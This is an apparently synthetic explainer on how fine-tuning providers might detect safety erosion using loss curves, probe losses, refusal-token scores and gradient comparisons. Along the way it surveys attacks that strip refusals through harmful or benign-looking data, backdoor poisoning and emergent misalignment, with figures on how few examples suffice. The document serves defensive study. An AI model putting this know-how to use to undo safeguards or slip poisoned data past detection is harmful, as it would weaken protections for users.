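# Using loss curves and gradient statistics to detect what a fine-tuning run is teaching

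## How fine-tuning services work and how training erodes safety

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular job. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example conversations, and the company (the provider) trains a copy of its model on them and hosts the result. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a short round of fine-tuning can undo this, whether or not the customer wants it to. Safety erosion is when further training weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as its developer intended.

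Providers can look for safety erosion in the customer's data and in the finished model's answers. They can also look for it during training, because they hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and can measure how each example changes them. Loss curves and gradient statistics are two such measurements. How much they reveal about what a run is teaching, beyond what the data and answers show, is an open question.

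### From upload to deployment

A fine-tuning job is a customer's request to train a provider's existing model on the customer's examples. The customer supplies a file in which each line holds a conversation, usually a user's message and the answer the customer wants, sometimes preceded by a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer picks a base model and can optionally set the number of epochs (full passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (which governs how large each update is). The provider runs everything else. Training takes minutes to hours, and at the end of each epoch the provider saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that moment.

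The safety checks that Microsoft and OpenAI describe all examine text, either the customer's data before training or the model's answers afterward. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity, the job fails before training starts. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful. The safety notes in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describe a similar test of the finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold.

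The fine-tuning business has been shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users on May 7, 2026 and will take no new jobs from anyone from January 6, 2027. Cohere, a smaller developer, deprecated its fine-tuning feature in September 2025, according to its *Understanding the Chat Fine-tuning Results*. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning. Its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) told existing customers that they could continue to train both models, and its platform also offers newer OpenAI models and several open ones. Microsoft's service is therefore the better guide to how jobs will run from now on.

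### What the provider can measure

Loss measures how poorly a language model predicts the desired response in a training example. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the response's tokens. If every token in the response gets a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If every token gets 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if every token gets 1, the loss is zero.

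The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It contains one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate.

Many services do not adjust all the weights. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as its method. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. If LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices whose shorter side is 32 entries, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers, under 2% of the original count. The gradient has one entry for each of those numbers.

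Customers see very little of the training process. OpenAI's API reference page *Jobs* lists the metrics returned with each checkpoint: the average loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens, on the training data and on any validation data the customer has set aside. It lists no gradients and no loss for individual examples. The provider has the weights, so it can measure much more.

| Stage | What the customer sees | What the provider can also measure |
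|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data; a failure notice if the data scan objects | The starting model's loss and gradient on every example |
| During training | Average loss and token accuracy | Loss and gradient per example; loss on held-back probes; how far the weights have moved, and in which direction |
| After training | The model's answers; the result of the safety test | The complete change in weights; the model's internal activations; estimates of which examples caused a behaviour |

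A probe here is an example that the provider holds out of training, such as a harmful answer or a refusal, and the probe loss is the model's loss on a fixed set of probes. Measuring it takes little computation because it needs only a forward run of the model. Gradients for individual examples take more computation and storage, because ordinary training computes only one combined gradient per batch, uses it, then discards it.

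### Three kinds of data that erode safety

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who might cause harm and what they can do. The customer controls the data, some of which may be harmful. The provider controls the training and wants a model that stays safe and does the customer's task as well as it would have without any defence. The provider also has two held-back datasets, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and the other pairing harmful questions with harmful answers. The second dataset must differ from whatever an attacker uploads, because otherwise the defence would only be recognising data the provider already had.

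Huang and colleagues' model assumes that customers cannot change the training settings, but the OpenAI and Microsoft services described above let them change three. This matters because the earliest work in the field found that the settings affect how much training damages safety.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the share of answers with the worst grade was their "harmfulness rate". Later studies mostly report a similar measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

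Openly harmful examples did the most damage for the least effort. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on ten pairs of harmful requests and answers cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example Llama-2 run took only five training steps, because a batch size of ten made each epoch a single update. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the damage spread well beyond the training examples. In Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, Qi and colleagues inferred that the training taught the model nothing new and only removed the guardrails from behaviour it was already capable of.

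Ordinary examples can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a popular public set of everyday instructions and answers, and the model's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on Dolly, a similar set, raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. When they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

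Newer models show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, including versions with extra safety training, on 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success rates rose from at most 7.3% to between 60% and 86%. With LoRA, the same 100 examples produced rates between 0.1% and 24.5%, and 5,000 examples produced rates between 9% and 59%.

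The figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate the loss of safety a paying customer would see. Training the standard Llama-3.1 model on those 100 examples also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by nearly 14 points, and few customers would keep a model that had lost so much. Qwen2.5 lost about five points. With LoRA, Llama-3.1 lost less than half a point. Some harmless datasets also have little effect on safety. Huang and colleagues report that training on film reviews labelled by sentiment barely changed how harmful their model was, though they had chosen a low learning rate partly to limit that change. Ordinary data can therefore make a model less safe, but the risk varies, and a provider cannot predict it from the dataset's topic.

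The third kind of data is narrow and flawed, such as programming answers with unmentioned security holes or bad medical advice in a confident tone. Training on it can produce emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Drawing on work by Jeremiah Giordani, Guo and colleagues suggest that narrow training interferes with internal dimensions on which safety also depends. Both of the usual checks can miss the problem. Whoever screens the data has to notice that the code is insecure or the advice is wrong, and a test made up of harmful requests may miss a model that behaves badly in reply to innocent questions.

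These categories describe the data, not the customer's motive. A careless company can upload openly harmful text from its own chat logs, and an attacker can upload text that looks ordinary. Qi and colleagues carried out such an attack with ten examples of cheerful obedience that contained nothing toxic.

An alternative to detection is to repair every model after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues say that providers usually do not consider this, because repeating the safety training for each job costs too much and may make the model worse at the customer's task. The cost now looks smaller than they supposed. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after a run on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after a run on 5,000. However, one of their repaired models lost more than 10 points on a reading test. Harmful data are also harder to offset. When Qi and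 colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate was still 23.0%. Inexpensive repair therefore reduces the need for elaborate monitoring of honest customers, but most of the case for monitoring dishonest customers remains.

### How training on one example changes another

All the signals from inside a run rest on one approximation. Suppose a probe has gradient h, and the provider takes one training step on a customer's example with gradient g. The step moves the weights by −ηg. For a small move, the change in a smooth function is roughly its slope times the move, so

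change in probe loss ≈ h · (−ηg) = −η g·h.

The dot product g·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on the example lowers the probe loss if g·h is positive and raises it if g·h is negative. Replacing h with g gives the step's effect on the example's own loss, −η g·g, which is a decrease equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient.

A toy model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. The probe is a harmful answer with gradient h = (1, 2).

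- One customer's example has gradient g = (3, 4). Its own loss falls by 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25. The loss on the harmful answer falls by 0.01 × (3 + 8) = 0.11, so the model has become more likely to give that answer.
- Another customer's example has gradient g = (4.47, −2.24). Its own loss also falls by 0.25, since the squares again add up to 25. But g·h is 4.47 − 4.48, practically zero, and the loss on the harmful answer stays where it was.

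The training loss curve is the same for both customers, yet only one of the runs teaches harm. A third example with gradient (−3, −4) would give the same curve while making the harmful answer *less* likely. The fall in an example's own loss depends only on the length of its gradient. The change in the probe's loss also depends on the angle between the two gradients, whose cosine is about 0.98 for the first customer and zero for the second. Gradient similarity, measured as the dot product or the cosine, is therefore an estimate of how training on one example changes the loss on another.

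Real training differs from the toy example in several ways. The formula ignores curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. The first customer's step has length 0.05, and a curvature of 88 along it would add ½ × 88 × 0.05² = 0.11 to the probe loss, cancelling the predicted fall completely. Curvature also changes during a run. Guo and colleagues measured it for refusals and found that in one part of the final layer it grew 11-fold after 100 harmless examples. The relation therefore holds only one step at a time, with both gradients recomputed at each step, and a comparison made once before training can become inaccurate. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale every entry of the gradient before moving the weights, so an accurate estimate has to use the rescaled step. Finally, h applies only to the probe it was computed for, so a provider whose probes are all recipes for weapons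 learns little about a run that teaches a model to give reckless medical advice.

### The positions

Much of the disagreement is about where along this chain to measure. Studies often report their results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Of the proposed methods, watching the loss takes the least computation. The toy example is a reason not to rely on the customer's own training curve, but a provider can plot probe losses beside it, which measure the effect of each step directly. A provider can also compare gradients by computing g·h for every example before training on any of them, but this takes more computation and has the approximation's faults. Another proposal is to track the weights and measure, after many steps, how far the model has moved along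 a harmful direction, a vector in weight space or activation space along which it becomes more willing to behave harmfully. Influence estimates trace behaviour back to data. They approximate how the model's behaviour would change if one training example were removed or given more weight, and so can point to the examples responsible.

The view opposed to all four is that a provider should judge the data and the finished model without examining the internals. The provider screens the customer's file with a content filter, meaning a classifier or language model that judges an example by its text, and then runs a set of test requests on the finished model. On this view, harmful behaviour is what matters, so the provider should test for it directly, and a signal from inside the run has to catch something that the filter and the tests would miss.

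## The case for watching the loss

A provider can watch three kinds of loss, and how much it learns about safety depends on which it watches. The training curve plots the average loss on the customer's examples over the run. Per-example loss is recorded separately for each example in the file over the run. Probe loss is the loss on answers that the provider holds back.

The training curve and the per-example losses show how well the model is learning the customer's data. In principle, they can also show that a file is unlike anything the model would normally write, or that some examples are much easier for the model than others. A probe loss can show whether the model is becoming more likely to give an answer the provider chose in advance, such as a polite refusal or instructions for making a weapon.

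### The run as a whole

In the toy example above, two customers had identical training curves, but only one was teaching the model to give a harmful answer. Averaging the loss over a large file hides even more. Suppose a customer mixes 10 harmful examples into 990 ordinary ones, and the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 on the ordinary examples and from 2.0 to 0.2 on the harmful ones. The average falls from 1.01 to 0.497, compared with 1.0 to 0.5 without the harmful examples, and two jobs with no harmful examples can easily differ by more than that.

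Training software usually also logs the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector at each step. The norm could be more informative than the loss. If safety training has made a model less likely to write harmful text, harmful examples might require larger updates, which would raise the norm at those steps.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, recorded gradient norms while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on the risky answers for about 700 steps, then on the safe answers, then on the risky ones again. The gradient norm spiked at both switches. Because the switch to safe answers also produced a spike, a spike shows only that the data have changed.

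The gradient norm was also lower during the safe phase than during the risky phases, which looks more promising. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist misalignment and therefore need larger updates on risky data. However, they later noticed that the safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones, and length alone could produce the same pattern. The loss is averaged over an answer's tokens, and an average over more tokens tends to have a smaller gradient because the gradients from individual tokens partly cancel. They then matched the lengths and repeated their behavioural tests, but they give no gradient norms for the matched data.

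The model's behaviour did not follow the gradient norm either. At regular intervals, Rao and colleagues asked the model eight innocent questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Before they matched the lengths, 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned when the risky answers came back, even though the gradient norm spiked. After they matched the lengths, the risky answers did misalign the model again. They concluded that gradient norms and similar internal signals did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

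That result comes from one model and one dataset. Even if the spike were reliable, it would be of little use to a provider. Training software normally shuffles a customer's file, which mixes harmful and harmless examples together and leaves no switch between them to detect. Every job also begins with a switch from the provider's own training data to the customer's, so a spike at that point wouldn't distinguish harmful jobs from harmless ones.

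### How fast the model learns each example

Per-example loss avoids the averaging problem, and it has worked in another field, starting with research on backdoors in image classifiers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some of the training images so that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with a particular label. The trained classifier works normally unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's label.

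In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how fast a classifier learns poisoned and clean images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the training images with each of nine attacks in turn. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that work on the classifier's internal features rather than on visible pixels. In general, the more reliably an attack worked, the faster the loss fell.

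This happens because a trigger is a shortcut. A model has to learn much less to recognise one fixed patch than to recognise a dog from many angles, and the patch predicts the label perfectly. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this. A trigger that was hard to learn would either fail or need many more poisoned images.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting whatever the classifier learns fastest fails as a defense. First, the loss on poisoned images falls rapidly only on average, so some of them still have a high loss and would escape deletion, and several strong attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Second, training longer before deleting does not help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. In addition, a poisoned image has a low loss only once the classifier has learned it, so the backdoor is already in place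 by the time the defender can identify the image.

Their method widens the gap. During early training, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, the algorithm reverses the update to push the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays around 0.5, but the classifier learns the poisoned images so quickly that their loss falls below it. The algorithm then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the classifier to unlearn them. Unlearning that 1% removed the backdoor even when the attacker had poisoned half the data.

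*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large later comparison of attacks and defences, confirmed that classifiers learn poisoned images faster in most cases, but it also found exceptions. With BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small patch on each poisoned image, the loss on those images was sometimes no lower than on the clean ones, even though the backdoor worked well on test images. Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping, which is common in image training, had cut the patch out of some training images.

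A second, more worrying exception is the label-consistent attack, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels. When such an attack had poisoned 10% of the data, Li and colleagues' method set aside 500 images, all of them poisoned. At 5%, it again set aside 500 images, but all of them were clean. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images, which shrinks as the share of poisoned images falls. The method therefore works best when attackers poison more of the data than they need to.

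We have little reason to expect the same pattern when a language model learns harmful answers, because they need not share a trigger or any other shortcut. How quickly a model learns a harmful answer depends mainly on how predictable the text already was, and fluent bad advice can be about as predictable as fluent good advice. As in the toy example, we can't tell from the fall in a training example's own loss which way that example pushes the model.

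Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether loss identifies the examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on about 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, with one topic per run. After each run they asked the model 44 questions, most unrelated to the training topic, and a second model scored how misaligned the answers were. They then ranked the training examples by a measure such as loss and retrained the model without those at the top or the bottom of the ranking. If the measure identifies the most harmful examples, removing the top-ranked ones should leave the model less misaligned than removing the bottom-ranked ones.

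On all three datasets, ranking the examples by training loss or length gave what Paulo and colleagues call "little or no predictive signal". Gradient-based rankings separated the examples clearly, so the examples did differ in how much damage they caused, though loss didn't predict it.

But all the examples in those files were bad advice, so the experiment tests whether loss can rank harmful examples, not whether it can separate them from harmless ones in a mixed file. It also used a single loss for each example, not the speed at which the loss fell. A provider that suspects a hidden trigger in a customer's file still has some reason to look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, because the shortcut argument could apply to text as well. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary harmful data, which has no trigger for the model to use as a shortcut.

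### The loss on held-back answers

The training curve and the per-example losses are computed only on text the customer supplies, so they show nothing about how the model responds to harmful requests unless the customer's file includes some. A probe loss is computed on text the provider supplies, which can include such requests.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues show what this adds. They started with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. They safety-trained it themselves on 1,000 examples from the public dataset BeaverTails, so they knew exactly which safe answers the model had learned. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples that mixed SST2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, with varying proportions of harmful questions and answers.

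As the proportion of harmful data rose, the model's loss on the safe answers after fine-tuning rose too, and it gave harmful answers more often. Its accuracy on the film reviews barely changed, so a customer or provider who tested it only on that task would have noticed nothing wrong.

The researchers also ran the same fine-tuning on a model without the safety training. Its loss on the safe answers started high and stayed about the same regardless of the proportion of harmful data. This suggests that the first model's loss rose because fine-tuning removed something that safety training had added, and not as a general side effect of training on harmful text.

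A further experiment tracked the loss on harmful answers during training. When the model trained only on harmful data, the loss fell on both those examples and harmful answers it had never seen. The fall on unseen answers is the useful one, since a provider's probes will not include the attacker's exact text. Training only on SST2, which barely affected safety, slightly raised the loss on harmful answers. On this evidence, a provider could set a simple alarm that triggers when the loss on harmful answers falls.

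The loss on unseen harmful answers also fell when the researchers trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with worked solutions. It fell less than it did with harmful data, and the model did not become significantly more harmful, but an alarm triggered by any fall in this loss would have gone off.

Huang and colleagues think the cause is probably format. GSM8K and the harmful dataset both consist of questions and written answers, whereas the answers in SST2 are only labels. Learning to write out an answer to a question makes every written answer a little more likely, including the harmful ones. The gradients of a maths example and a harmful example can therefore have a positive dot product because the examples share a format, even if their content has nothing in common.

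A provider could try to correct for this with a third set of probes, containing harmless answers in the same format as the harmful ones. If the loss falls equally on both, the model is probably learning the format, but if it falls further on the harmful answers, the model is learning something about harm. The survey reports no test of such a control, so we don't know how well it would work. The loss on refusals gives another check, because learning to solve maths problems need not make a refusal less likely.

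An alarm about a harmless-looking file is not necessarily a mistake, because fine-tuning on such data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned models from eight chat models and ordinary public datasets. GSM8K, a set of maths problems, left refusals nearly unchanged in most of them, but in OLMo-2-13B it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 23 to 35 percentage points. An alarm about GSM8K could therefore be false for one model and correct for another. Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 of the standard LoRA runs that used it.

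The Llama-2 experiments were also an easy test for probe loss. The researchers trained the model on its safe answers for 50 epochs, until the loss was almost zero, then measured the loss on those same answers. A rise from nearly zero is easy to see, and part of it may come from the model forgetting particular sentences. The safe answers and the harmful data also both came from BeaverTails. A commercial model has had much broader safety training, and a customer's harmful data may look nothing like the provider's probes. The experiments show that probe losses move in the expected direction when safety erodes, but not how often an alarm would be right.

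### The first words of the answer

A probe loss averaged over a long answer can hide a large change in the model's behavior. For example, a harmful answer of 200 tokens might begin with three tokens of agreement. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each of those three a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 197 a probability of 0.5, because an answer is fairly predictable once it is under way. The average loss is 0.75. If fine-tuning raises the first three probabilities to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the average loss falls only to 0.68, but the chance that the model opens with those three tokens rises from one in a million to 73%.

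Several studies from 2026 therefore measure the opening directly. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) adds up the probabilities that a model gives to 22 refusal openings when replying to a harmful request. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning cut this total from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Expressed as a loss (the negative logarithm), that is a rise from at most 0.65 to at least 2.7, which would be hard to miss on a graph.

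*GradShield* (2026) proposes a safety score based on two words. Before fine-tuning, the three models it examines usually begin their replies to harmful requests with "I", as in "I cannot". After enough harmful fine-tuning, they begin nearly every reply with "Sure". The score is the difference between the model's raw scores for those two words, before conversion to probabilities. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this difference dropped sharply after training on a single harmful example but stayed fairly stable after training on a single harmless one.

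A hand-picked list of words might leave out important ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derived theirs in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had safety training, with its base model, which has not. They had the trained model answer harmful questions, then compared the probabilities the two models gave every possible next token at each position in the answers. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average increase in probability "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

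Raising the scores of all 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising 50 random tokens instead gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model could often refuse, or at least avoid helping, using other words. So a high probability for these tokens goes with safe answers, but a low probability does not prove that the model has stopped refusing.

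Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K mixed with harmful data and measured the model after each epoch. The average probability of the safety tokens in reply to harmful requests fell steadily, and the share of safe answers fell with it. Including maths problems makes this closer to a realistic attack than training on harmful data alone. A separate run on GSM8K alone would have made the result more useful by showing how far the probability falls without harmful data.

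This measurement could raise false alarms. Training a model to reply in Spanish, or to turn down requests with a company's own phrase, would lower the probability of "I cannot" without making the model less safe. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* adds up the probabilities of many refusal phrases, which reduces the problem only if the list includes the new wording. A provider could also run the same measurement on harmless requests to see whether the model has changed how it opens all its answers or only those where it should refuse.

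Cao and colleagues offer evidence about why the opening is so informative. They trained a linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two kinds as well as it had in the original model. This held for all 138 fine-tuned models, including those that answered most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation, while the others kept 87%.

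The weakened models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but the state from which they produced the first word of the answer had changed. This change fits the measurements of refusal words and suggests that a provider should concentrate its probes on the start of the answer, though Cao and colleagues do not claim that it causes the loss of refusals.

### What a probe loss can and cannot tell a provider

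Of the three losses, only the probe loss is a reliable guide to safety, because it depends on the direction in which training changes the model. The training curve and the per-example losses depend on how strongly the customer's examples push the model to change, whatever the direction. The provider measures the probe loss directly on the model, so it needs no approximation, and it reflects the combined effect of every training step so far.

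The main weakness of probing is that it detects only what the probes cover, which is a serious problem with emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, were largely unaffected. A provider that watched only for weakening refusals would probably have missed the misalignment. Catching it would take probes that check for behavior such as giving reckless financial advice in reply to an ordinary question.

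A provider would also have to set the alarm threshold separately for each base model. Cao and colleagues found that their activation measure ranked the fine-tuned versions of any one model well, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93 against the rise in harmful answers, but that its level wasn't comparable across models. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose refusals had clearly weakened kept 57% to 76% of the original separation. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50%, although they answered at most 8 percentage points more harmful requests than before. This measure uses activations rather than loss, but refusal probabilities probably need separate thresholds too, since the five models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* started between 0.52 and 0.92.

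Finally, when the probe loss on harmful answers falls, the provider learns that something in the recent batches lowered it, but not which examples were responsible. To identify them, the provider has to compare the examples' gradients one at a time.

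## The case for comparing gradients with harmful directions

Some training data, such as Alpaca, weakens a model's refusals without containing anything harmful. Supporters of gradient comparison argue that reading such data cannot reveal the danger, because the text does not show what training on it will do. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look instead for a signal of "how an example changes the model rather than what the example looks like". The gradient is an obvious candidate because it determines the update to the model's weights.

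The comparison uses the dot product introduced earlier. A harmful direction in weight space is the opposite of a harmful answer's gradient. Training on a customer's example moves the model in that direction if the example's gradient points the same way as the harmful answer's. A provider can also compare the example's gradient with that of a refusal, where the warning sign is that the two point in opposite directions.

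Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, made the comparison for whole datasets. They mixed ordinary task data with varying proportions of harmful questions and answers, then measured the cosine between the gradient of the mixture and the gradient of a set of safe answers. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Though small, these values are much larger in magnitude than the cosine of about 0.0003 that is typical of two random directions in a space of ten million dimensions.

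Yi and colleagues used the comparison to change the training. They subtracted the part of the customer's gradient that opposed the safe answers whenever the two gradients conflicted, then added the gradient of the safe answers. When a quarter of the data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. Their method reduced this to 4.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. Mixing safety examples into the data instead reduced the rate only to 37.5%.

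But a negative cosine does not prove that the data is harmful. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) measured the same conflict in a base model while it learned a user's task and safe answers together. More than 35% of the gradients conflicted, and adding harmful prompts made the conflict worse. A dataset-wide cosine, like an average loss, also changes little when only a few examples are harmful. If making a quarter of the data harmful lowers the cosine by 0.07, then ten harmful examples in a thousand would lower it by about 0.003, so finding those ten requires a score for each example.

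### Harmless examples that do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored the examples in Alpaca and Dolly after using keywords to strip out harmful content and safety training examples. For reference they took ten harmful requests about illegal activities. They paired each request once with a harmful answer and once with refusals, and averaged the gradients of each group for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If g is the gradient of an ordinary example, h the average for the harmful answers and r the average for the refusals, the score is

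score = g·h − g·r.

The first term estimates how much training on the example makes the harmful answers more likely, and the second does the same for the refusals. A high score means training on the example should move the model from refusing those requests towards answering them.

Two choices in the calculation affect the ranking. He and colleagues computed gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing. They also scaled all gradients to the same norm. Without this scaling, the ranking favoured short answers, whose gradients tend to have larger norms for the reason given in the discussion of gradient norms.

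They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples and gave each copy 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the attack success rate was the share that got the worst grade. The rate was 66.5% for the selected Alpaca examples, compared with 13.0% for 100 random ones, and 53.3% for Dolly, compared with 8.2%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples, which a content filter would reject, gave 65.8%, about the same as the selected Alpaca examples.

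The paper's best-known figure, an attack success rate above 70%, comes from a different method, which compares the model's activations instead of its gradients. That method reached 71.0% on Alpaca but only 31.8% on Dolly. It ranked the maths problems in GSM8K backwards, with the 100 examples it rated most dangerous giving a rate of 18.3% and the 100 it rated safest giving 47.3%. The gradient score was therefore more consistent.

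The ranking worked only with the refusal term. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to harmful answers alone, the top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9% and the bottom 100 gave 47.9%. With the refusal term, the top 100 gave 53.3% and the bottom 100 gave 17.5%. They suspect that similarity to harmful answers also reflects other features of the data. One may be a shared question-and-answer format, which Huang and colleagues suspected of distorting the probe loss when they trained on GSM8K. Subtracting the dot product for refusals from the one for harmful answers cancels some of what the two kinds of response have in common.

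Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or maths questions. In one selection from Alpaca, 45 of the top 100 instructions asked for a list. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists. The attack success rate after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that a model that has learned to begin with "1." may have become less likely to begin with "I'm sorry". Whatever the mechanism, this is strong evidence that training on content a filter would have no reason to flag, such as a numbered list of tips for saving money, can make a model less safe.

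The ranking was sensitive to the reference examples. When He and colleagues used requests involving hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 Alpaca examples gave a rate of 40.2%. In a smaller test, using five harmful reference examples instead of ten cut the rate from 54.8% to 17.1%. In later comparisons with other scores, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, found a case in which the examples this method ranked highest did less damage than random ones.

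These experiments trained models on the worst 100 examples, but a provider wants to delete the worst examples and train on the rest. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tried this with 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, using the gradient score to remove 2,000 from each set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 52.0% with Alpaca and from 80.5% to 71.5% with Dolly, compared with 11.0% for the original model. A small group of examples can be enough to break a model's refusals, and removing the worst fifth of a dataset may leave many others that do the same.

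### Cleaning a customer's file

*GradShield* turns the idea into a procedure for a provider. Let S be its safety score from the previous section: the model's raw score for beginning its reply to a harmful request with "I", minus its raw score for "Sure". Let u be the update that the optimiser derives from a customer's example, so that a training step moves the weights by −ηu. The step changes S by approximately −η u·∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of S. The example's score is

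score = u·∇S.

A positive score means that training on the example pushes the model from "I" towards "Sure". Because u is the optimiser's update rather than the raw gradient, the score accounts for the rescaling that AdamW and similar optimisers apply. Computing the score takes only one harmful request. Across 500 training examples, scores computed with one request correlated at 0.92 with the average scores from nine others.

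#### What the theorem proves

The score approximates a more natural measure called leave-one-out. To apply that measure directly, a provider would train the model with and without an example and compare the safety of the results. Repeating this for every example in a file would take far too long. *GradShield* offers a theorem that connects the two:

safety without the example − safety with it = η × (average of u·∇S) + an error of order nη².

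Here n is the number of training steps, and safety means S averaged over a set of harmful requests. The average on the right is over those requests and the model's weights during training. The theorem assumes that S is differentiable, the optimiser's updates are bounded, and the learning rate is constant and small.

Comparing two runs shows why this holds. They use the same examples in the same order, except that one run has an extra example at some point. The runs are identical until the extra step, which changes S by about −η u·∇S and so produces the main term. After that, the two models' weights differ by an amount of order η, so the effect of each later step on safety differs between them by an amount of order η². These differences add up over at most n later steps to give the error term.

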